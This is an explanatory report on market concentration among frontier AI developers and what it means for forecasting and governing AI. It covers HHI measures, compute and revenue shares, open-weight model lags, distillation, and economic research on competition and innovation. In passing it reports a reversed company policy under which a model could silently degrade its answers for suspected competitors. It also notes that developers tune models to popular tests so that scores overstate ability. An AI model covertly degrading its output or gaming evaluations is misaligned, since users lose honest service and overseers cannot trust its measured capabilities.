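# Does concentration among frontier AI developers make progress easier to forecast and govern?

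## What is being asked, and how is concentration measured?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples in 2026. Few organisations can do this work. Some people who follow the field think this makes the technology easier to predict and oversee. Others think it slows useful work, hides much of it and makes any one company's mistakes more serious.

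Forecasting and governing are separate tasks, and concentration may make one easier without making the other easier. For example, a government could know which system a company will finish next year but have no power to stop it.

### Training runs and compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly more accurate. Compute is the computing power this takes, which developers and regulators measure in individual arithmetic operations.

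Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models because more compute lets a developer give the model more parameters, which lets it capture more patterns, and train it on more data, which sets the parameters better. Researchers who trained series of models at increasing sizes found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, and better prediction usually brought better performance on tasks the models had not been specifically trained for. Each further drop in error takes a multiple of the previous compute, so costs rise quickly. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that training compute has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, or grown roughly a thousandfold every five years. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new version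 of a frontier model in the billions of dollars. This cost is the main reason there are so few frontier developers.

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to a model's capability. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article about an expert assessment backed by many governments, attributes much of the progress of 2025 to better techniques and little to larger runs. One such technique has an already trained model attempt many problems and reinforces the attempts that succeed, producing what developers call reasoning models. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many rules written before these models appeared identified the frontier by compute and would have missed them, although they were clearly at the frontier.

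Laws still need a threshold for deciding which developers they cover, and compute is easy to count. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), also known as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", which the National Law Review explains as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous year. The largest training runs probably crossed the 10²⁶ mark only in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Counting companies that have a frontier safety framework, a document describing the tests and precautions a developer plans to adopt as its models improve,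 gives a different list. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found at least 12 such companies. Some of those 12 are well behind the leaders.

### Number, lead and size

"Concentration" can mean that there are few developers, that one developer is far ahead of the rest, or that each developer is very large. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

Rosenbluth (1955), in *Measures of Concentration*, complained that economists used "concentration" in many senses, and he separated the number of firms in an industry, the inequality between them and their average size. He pointed out that knowing 10 percent of firms control 95 percent of output tells us little about competition, because that 10 percent might be one firm or a hundred. A pure monopoly has no inequality because it has only one firm, and that firm may be small if the industry is small. Which of two industries ranks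 as more concentrated can also depend on how many firms are counted. In the United States in 1947, the top three cigarette makers held a larger share of their industry's fixed assets than the top three car makers held of theirs, but the largest car maker held a larger share than the largest cigarette maker.

In most industries, the leader is the firm that sells the most. A frontier AI developer can lead in sales or in capability, for example by having a model that rivals will need six months to match. The developer with the most capable model may not lead in sales, because it may keep that model for internal use and sell a weaker one. A developer's best unreleased model is its internal frontier, and the best model available to the public is the public frontier. Market shares give no information about the internal frontier.

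### The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near 0, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 (100 squared), for a monopoly.

Suppose four developers hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of all use of AI models. The HHI is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

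Squaring the shares gives larger firms extra weight, so the leader, with 40 percent of the market, contributes more than half of the index. An HHI of 3,000 is hard to interpret by itself, so economists often convert it into a "numbers equivalent", the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI. This is 10,000 divided by the HHI, so a market with these four unequal developers is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 equal ones. Akimitsu credits this interpretation to the economist Morris Adelman, who published it in 1969.

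Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units of use, such as two questions, went to the same developer. In the example that chance is 30 percent. Ecologists use the same sum to calculate the chance that two randomly caught animals belong to the same species, and they call it Simpson's Diversity Index. *The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* argues that the HHI's theoretical foundations lie in ecology, not economics.

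The index blends number and inequality into one figure. Rosenbluth gives the exact relation, which on the 10,000-point scale is

HHI = 10,000 × (1 + c²) / n,

where n is the number of firms and c is the standard deviation of their sizes divided by the average size. For the four developers above, c² is 0.2, and 10,000 × 1.2 / 4 gives 3,000 again. Very different industries can therefore share a score, as these invented ones show.

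| Market shares (percent) | Developers | HHI | Numbers equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 4 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 50, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 2,500 | 4 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 5 | 2,000 | 5 |

The top two rows matter for AI because they show that an industry of six developers, one of them dominant, can have the same HHI as an industry of four close rivals, although a regulator or a nervous competitor would see the two as very different. The HHI also ignores absolute size, so it would not change if every developer grew tenfold. Nor does it measure capability, so a developer with a year's lead and a modest market share counts the same as any other developer with that share.

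U.S. federal antitrust agencies use the HHI to screen mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* classes a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, the level produced by about five and a half equal-sized firms. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves a market above that level and raises the HHI by more than 100 points, though the companies can try to rebut the presumption. Merging firms with percentage shares a and b adds 2ab points, so a merger of the two smallest developers in the example (20 and 10 percent) would add 400.

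The HHI threshold for a "highly concentrated" market was 1,800 from 1982, rose to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration decided to keep the 2023 guidelines. Older labels still appear in the literature. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) computes an HHI of 2,086 for AI model services in early 2026 and calls the market "moderately concentrated", which was correct under the 2010 threshold, but the market would count as highly concentrated under the current one.

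Any HHI also depends on what its author counted. Akimitsu gets about 1,150 from usage shares on one platform that routes requests to many models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business links between organisations and finds the equivalent of 27.6 equal firms in AI models. Akimitsu's rule of thumb is that a concentration figure is informative if customers would struggle to switch to anything outside the market as defined, but misleading if the market is defined too widely. Missing data matter less, because the possible error can be small. If a source lists firms with shares of 40, 30 and 20 percent and groups the remaining 10 percent as "other", the HHI must be between 2,900 and 3,000.

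The Justice Department's guideline allows the agencies to measure concentration by counting significant competitors when market shares are hard to measure or when a wide gap separates the main competitors from the rest. Both conditions hold in frontier AI, so a plain count of developers is often less misleading than a measure based on shares. Economists warn that concentration alone, however it is measured, does not establish market power.

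### What "easier to forecast" and "easier to govern" mean

A forecast of AI progress is a statement about what the best systems will be able to do and by when. If a forecaster predicts that AI systems will first run a month-long software project without help in December 2028, and the systems do it in June 2028, the forecast is off by six months. If concentration makes progress easier to forecast, such errors should be smaller across many questions fixed in advance.

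Whether concentration makes progress more predictable depends on who is forecasting. A developer's own staff know what is in training. Rivals learn a good deal from job offers, published research and released products. Governments may get to test a model before it launches, and the public mostly learns of it on launch day. If two leading developers merged and stopped publishing, their staff would probably make smaller forecasting errors than before, and everyone else would make larger ones.

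Ball defines governing as setting rules for how people use systems and resources, enforcing those rules, settling disputes about them and holding violators to account. He does not equate governing with total control, which he thinks nobody could achieve over AI, and says much of it operates through incentives such as fines, liability and legal protection. Four abilities cover what matters for this report.

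- Seeing means knowing what developers are building and how it behaves. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, commits Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, on the model of the supervisors whom some bank regulators place inside banks.
- Setting rules means writing requirements that fit the technology and still fit it a year later. Ball's example of the difficulty is a fixed compute threshold, which covers only the leaders at first and then sweeps in smaller firms as the frontier moves on.
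- Enforcing means making a violation cost more than it gains, which is harder when the violator can outspend the regulator in court.
- Stopping means being able to halt a training run, delay a release or withdraw a model already in use.

A small industry might score well on some of these and badly on others. For example, four companies are easy to list, but they may be very hard to stop if hospitals, banks and the army all depend on their models.

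### The two views

One argument for having fewer developers is that they are easier to monitor. Ball argues that because a small number of firms build frontier systems, their development is "relatively legible to the law" without a big expansion of the state. Dangerous abilities are also likely to appear at the frontier first, so a government that monitors a few companies can see what many people will soon have. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that while a few big companies held the frontier, regulators could act on those companies and leave ordinary users alone. The same reasoning applies to forecasting. If each new model takes billions of dollars and a vast data centre, a forecaster has only a handful of investment plans to follow.

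Concentration could also affect racing, which means cutting care or testing to get somewhere before a rival. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, a short essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a safety-conscious company with a clear lead could go slowly but might not dare to if it had close competitors. Companies that believe they are in a race will speed up even if they are not, and a company with no competitors has little reason to believe it is in one. Amodei wants frontier companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such an agreement might hold among four companies but would not among forty.

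The opposing case concerns who holds the power that concentration creates. Konwinski says a handful of secretive companies already decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed it had the right to make that decision. He argues that safety comes from error correction, as it did in medicine and aviation, and that error correction requires many outsiders who can inspect the work and point out mistakes. Closed companies exclude those outsiders, which he thinks also hurts progress because fewer people can try ideas the leaders have overlooked.

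Big companies also have reasons to overlook their own faults. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that frontier companies have incentives to test too little and under-report risks so they can release sooner. Having only a few companies does not by itself remove these incentives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the present industry as a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and objects to letting them police themselves. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expects that government support for the bottlenecks that keep the field small would restrict access to AI's benefits and invite regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

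Finally, a mistake in a concentrated industry has wider effects. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, compares frontier developers to the largest banks, whose failure can bring down other institutions, and gives this as a reason to regulate them at source. AI Impacts shares part of this worry. It favours having one company at each stage of production, with separate firms for chips, data, base models and so on, because any one of them could then slow the others down. A single company that owned every stage would end the race, but everything would then depend on that company's judgement.

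These arguments depend on different senses of concentration. Ball's regulator needs the number of developers to be small, while AI Impacts' cautious company needs a long lead. In an industry of four large, evenly matched companies, the regulator would have few developers to oversee, but the cautious company would have no lead that let it slow down.

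## How concentrated is frontier AI development today?

Judging by revenue, compute and capability, about three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) can build the most capable AI systems. Many other developers, mostly Chinese, are a few months behind them. Published HHI figures for AI models don't measure how many companies can build such systems. They range from about 490, when every notable model released in a year is counted, to more than 5,500, when models are grouped by country.

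### From models down to chips

Akimitsu calculated an HHI for each layer of the industry, from AI models down to the minerals in computer chips, using data as of July 2026. These are the main results, each with the number of equal-sized competitors that would give the same score.

| What Akimitsu measures | Largest share | HHI | Numbers equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | not given | about 490 | 20 |
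| Use of models on one platform, by developer | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, by company | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models released in early 2026, by developer's country | not given | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by company | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits, by company | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

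High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into a working chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of this packaging. The machines that print the circuits on chips all come from one Dutch company, ASML. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about concentration in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry.

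That is right about chips but much less convincing about models, because the low scores for models don't measure the ability to build a frontier system.

The HHI of 490 is based on a list of 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, and each model counts once. A model that only matches what the leaders sold a year earlier therefore counts as much as the best model in the world. If three leading developers each release ten models in a year and twenty weaker ones each release five, the HHI is about 470, about the same as in an unconcentrated industry with 21 equal competitors. But if only the three leaders can build systems near the limit of what is possible, the HHI for that activity is 3,333. Adding more weaker developers would lower the first figure but not the second.

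The usage score has a different weakness. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to many companies' models, and it covers only the people who use that service. Cheap models do very well there. Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, against 33 percent for American developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, notes that the phone maker Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of OpenRouter's volume within a year of releasing its first models. Most people who use Anthropic's Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter at all, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps databases on AI companies, chips and models.)

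The country score is high because nearly all these models come from China and the United States. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 and American ones 68, for an HHI a little over 4,000. The jump to 5,539 is based on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026, and Akimitsu calls it provisional.

### Revenue and compute

Revenue is much more concentrated than usage on OpenRouter. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026 at more than $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Anthropic's lead is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so the two companies take more than half of it.

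The HHI again depends on how the market is defined. In the whole $200 billion market, OpenAI and Anthropic alone contribute about 1,450 points, but that market includes many firms that build no models. Among companies whose main business is developing models, which excludes Google, the HHI is near 5,300, and every company except OpenAI and Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a year. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Chinese developers therefore earn very little of the world's AI revenue, despite having two-thirds of the traffic on OpenRouter.

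Compute is spread more evenly among the leaders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five American developers was using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
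| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If these five were the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be about 2,200, the same as in a market of about four and a half equal-sized firms. The ranges are wide, especially for Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips but use many of them for advertising, video recommendations or cloud customers. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

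The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent.

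The distribution of compute spending among frontier developers is changing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### How far behind are the followers?

The ranking of the leading AI models keeps changing. When Korinek and Vipra first drafted *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), their analysis of the AI market, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4. The top four models were then so close that people comparing two answers side by side would prefer the first-ranked model to the fourth only about 58 percent of the time.

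Two years later the top group is smaller. Gul describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google trailed the other two in AI systems that carry out long programming tasks but was still in the race. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), a study that the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for a technology trade association, stresses that market leaders keep being overtaken and treats this as a sign of effective competition. CCIA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the observation about overtaking fits the record. It also means that no company now has a long enough lead to slow down, as the cautious company in AI Impacts' argument does.

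There are better measurements of the gap between the leaders and everyone else. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a company first sold access to a closed model that scored at least as high on a broad capability index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The best model's lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot released it.

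Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity skills and about seven for working out furniture assembly from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. One likely reason the estimates differ is that trailing developers tune their models to well-known tests, so scores on those tests overstate the models' abilities.

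All these estimates compare released products. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, followers are further behind the internal frontier than these estimates. Even so, Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. A government that watches only three companies would get a few months' notice of what many others will be able to do, and perhaps a year's notice of what anyone with a good graphics card will be able to do.

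### Why few companies can compete

Korinek and Vipra attribute the small number of leading developers mainly to their cost structure. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers the developer has. Adapting the model to a particular kind of work is a smaller fixed cost, and answering one more question costs little. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train and $10 a year to serve each customer. To break even in a year, a developer with 10 million customers has to collect $210 from each, while a developer with 200 million needs only $20. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries.

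About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running models for its users. Adding a customer therefore costs an AI developer more than it costs an ordinary software company, which can do it almost for free, and this weakens the advantage of size. However, the fixed cost of developing a leading model is larger than the price of the final training run, which favors large developers. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and a competitor who wants to lead has to pay for experiments too.

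The chips and good researchers that frontier AI development needs are both scarce, and a single company sells about 86 percent of AI processors. Korinek and Vipra argue that the two shortages reinforce each other, because researchers want to work where the compute is. Pay is higher there too. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer. Data has also become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software.

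Links between AI developers and cloud companies can shut out rivals. Google makes its own AI chips, owns its data centres and collects data from YouTube and its other services. In 2024 Microsoft was both OpenAI's main investor and its exclusive cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra worried that it could use that position to stifle OpenAI while building competing models. That danger has receded because OpenAI signed cloud deals with Google in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, but OpenAI still depends on cloud companies because it owns very little of the computing infrastructure it uses.

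Korinek and Vipra also conclude that if the cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market for it, the market can support fewer and fewer developers, and in the end perhaps only one. In 2024 they said nobody could tell which would grow faster. So far revenue has kept up. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026, while spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. Rising costs alone therefore don't explain the pressure on other developers, which comes from two companies collecting most of the new revenue.

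A developer whose internal models are better at programming and research can use them to build the next model sooner, and this feedback loop may steadily widen its lead over rivals. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. By October, it found that the value of the coding tools OpenAI's researchers used was doubling roughly every month. If the loop becomes strong, the short lags described above will be a poor guide to the future.

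### What lets newcomers catch up

Yet new companies are still entering the field. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three highest-rated models. Gul counts dozens of companies in China with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

Followers spend less than the leader because they don't have to repeat all its failed experiments. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, several developers produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Developers learn each other's ideas from published papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Just knowing that something works also helps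 them decide where to put their effort.

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI doubts that copying closes a gap that large. A follower who learns a new method on the day of a release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The big companies also copy. They read the academic literature and hire from smaller rivals, and open-weight models are the easiest of all to study.

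### Distillation

The most disputed shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and uses its answers as training examples. This works even with modest amounts of text. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model of similar size scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent.

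Distillation has limits. Small models can't absorb everything, distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a model still needs a lot of its own trial and error to learn to reason across many kinds of problem. A leading company can also refuse to sell access to its best model. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but does not remove it.

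Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, thinks that much text could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. American developers also distil, but from their own models. OpenAI distils its full models into smaller "mini" versions, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

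If Epoch AI's estimate is right, distillation covers only part of the tenfold gap, and good research and efficient engineering explain the rest of how Chinese models stay so close. A crackdown on distillation will partly test this. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip export controls and action against distillation could together leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If the crackdown works and the lag still stays near three or four months, Chinese developers were probably keeping up mostly without distillation.

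### How many frontier developers will there be?

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four scenarios that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much it costs to build a competitive one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, many companies make them, as with generic medicines. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, a few giants sell them, as with crude oil. If models differ and are cheap to build, there are many separate frontiers in fields such as medicine or manufacturing, each with its own leaders. If models remain different and are expensive to build, only a few very large companies stay at the frontier, a scenario called "Big AI". Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify what investors now pay for shares in the leading developers. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios.

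Costs are clearly high today, but it is less clear how interchangeable the models are. Traffic on OpenRouter suggests that they are interchangeable for much work, and that customers there will accept a cheaper model that is a few months behind. Revenue suggests otherwise, because customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic over $100 billion a year even though free models exist. Both can be true if the market splits, with a few companies selling the most capable systems at a high price and many others selling everything else.

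An illustrative projection by Epoch AI shows how quickly AI compute could become concentrated. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent in five. This depends on their revenue continuing to grow at rates no company of their size has achieved before.

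Growth might also stop abruptly. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those that followed the railway booms could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Korinek and Vipra describe a similar pattern among internet platforms, where years of heavy losses ended in a shake-out and the few survivors earned monopoly profits. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so a sharp fall in investors' confidence would hurt nearly everyone. Google, which has other income, would probably suffer less than companies that rent their compute and rely on outside funding. A crash could also leave a lot of cheap computing power for newcomers to rent, though they would have to raise money just after investors had lost heavily.

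Some consolidation has happened without mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with smaller firms. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's payments for that site and part of a second could reach $15 billion a year. xAI still builds its own models, so the number of frontier developers did not change, even though xAI had rented a large part of its compute to a rival.

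## Do fewer, larger firms innovate faster or slower?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether a few large firms invent more than many small ones, and they have no general answer. Research on single industries is more useful because it shows what the answer depends on. In most respects that matter, AI looks like an industry where close competition speeds up innovation, though competitors beyond the first four or five serious ones probably add little.

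### Schumpeter and Arrow

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that most progress came from big business. As Shapiro (2012) explains in *Competition and Innovation*, Schumpeter did not favor entrenched monopolies, but he thought the hope of temporary market power made research worth the expense. A large firm also gains more from each improvement. Cutting a product's cost by $1 is worth $10 million a year to a firm that sells 10 million units a year, but only $100,000 to one that sells 100,000. Schumpeter also thought large firms could finance research more easily, an advantage Shapiro considers much less important now that venture capital exists.

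In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does, because the invention replaces a profit the monopolist already earns. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $60 to make. A monopolist does best by charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. Competing firms would charge $60 and earn no profit. A monopolist that invents a cheaper way to make the product can use it itself, while an inventor in the competitive industry can charge every firm a royalty.

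| | Cost falls from $60 to $40 | Cost falls from $60 to $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolist's profit before | $400 | $400 |
| Monopolist's profit after | $900 | $2,025 |
| Monopolist's gain | $500 | $1,625 |
| Inventor's royalties under competition | $800 | $2,025 |

The inventor in the competitive industry gains $400 more than the monopolist from the big invention, which is exactly what the monopolist was already earning. The inventor gains only $300 more from the small invention, but the difference is proportionally larger, at 60 percent instead of 25 percent.

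The hard disk industry fits this pattern. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, describes Mitsuru Igami's work on why new entrants were quicker than established makers to bring out new kinds of drive. One reason may be that a new drive took sales from the established makers' older ones.

Arrow's argument assumes a monopolist protected by barriers that keep everyone else out. He regarded a temporary leader that newcomers can displace with their own inventions as closer to a competitive firm than to a monopolist. He also allowed that a monopolist may keep more of an invention's value when others could easily copy it. His ranking covers inventions that make an existing product cheaper, and *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that it can reverse when the invention is a new product that competes with the old one.

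### The inverted U

Perhaps a little competition speeds up innovation and a lot slows it down. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues built a model of this pattern in *Competition and Innovation* (2005) and tested it on British data.

In the model, each industry has two firms that sell the same product and are either level in technology or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms that avoid undercutting each other can earn 50 each, so pulling ahead is worth another 50. If they compete on price, they earn nothing, and pulling ahead is worth the full 100. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to do research (the escape-competition effect). It also discourages laggards (the Schumpeterian effect), because catching up brings a laggard 50 if level firms avoid undercutting each other, but only a chance of getting ahead later if they compete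 on price.

The rate at which each level firm makes advances is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

where π is a leader's profit, Δ is the fraction of that profit a level firm gains by pulling ahead (0.5 with full collusion, 1 in a price war), and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying. A laggard's own rate is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀,

which falls as n₀ rises. With π = 0.5 and h = 0.2, moving from full collusion to a price war raises the level firms' rate from 0.53 to 0.82 and lowers the laggard's from 0.42 to 0.29.

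The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how much of the time an industry's firms are level. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries stay level and more competition spurs innovation. When competition is fierce, one level firm soon pulls ahead, so most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged laggard, and more competition discourages the laggard further. As competition increases, total innovation therefore rises and then falls, though the changes can be very small. In the example above, the industry's total rate of advance rises from 0.782 to a peak of 0.785 and then falls to 0.753.

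Aghion and colleagues tested this on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average ratio of profit to sales, so 1 means perfect competition. They avoided the HHI because many British firms sell abroad, which makes shares of the British market misleading.

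"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" reports that patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5 percent, close to the middle of the sample. On its fitted curve, an industry with 10 percent margins would produce a little over a third fewer weighted patents than one at the peak. The curve kept its shape when the analysis used privatisations, the European single market and British competition rulings as outside shocks to competition, which makes it less likely that innovation was driving competition. Industries whose firms had similar levels of technology had more innovation at every level of competition, and a steeper curve.

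This is good evidence that the relationship is not a straight line. It is much weaker evidence on how many firms an industry should have, because an industry with three firms can have thinner margins than one with thirty. Earlier studies had found negative, positive and hump-shaped relationships in different samples. Goettler and Gordon, discussed next, think cross-industry studies struggle because the effect of competition depends on features that vary between industries.

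### Did AMD make Intel innovate more?

From 1993 to 2004, Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95 percent of the processors in personal computers, and processor performance doubled roughly every seven quarters. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) asked what would have happened without AMD. They built a model in which consumers decide when to upgrade and the two firms set prices and research budgets with the future in mind. They fitted it to 48 quarters of data on prices, quality, costs and market shares, then simulated the market with Intel alone.

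Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2 percent faster, but prices would have been about 50 percent higher, leaving consumers worse off by $12 billion a year. Intel alone would have spent about $1.7 billion a quarter on research, twice what the two firms spent together, for very little extra progress.

The reason is that processors last, so Intel was competing with the chips it had already sold. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements. A monopolist had to make much better chips to persuade people to upgrade, and it could charge a high price when they did. In the model, an Intel monopoly would have innovated less than the duopoly if first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, or if customers had cared a lot about quality and little about price.

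Goettler and Gordon also simulated Intel locking AMD out of part of the market, as AMD had accused it of doing. (Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle the claims.) Innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market. It was then 4.8 percent faster than with open competition, about the same as under a monopoly.

### Hard disk makers

Hard disk manufacturing went from about a dozen global firms to three in twenty years. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) uses data on that consolidation to estimate how the incentive to innovate changes with the number of firms. In the model, firms take turns at random, and on its turn a firm can buy a rival, improve its technology, quit or carry on. Igami and Uetake inferred the cost of each choice from what the real firms did between 1996 and 2016.

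They found that the incentive to innovate rose as the number of firms went from one to four or five, then levelled off. They explain on LSE's business blog that a strong firm doesn't care whether its thirteenth competitor survives, while a weak firm in a crowded industry expects to quit and sees no point in investing.

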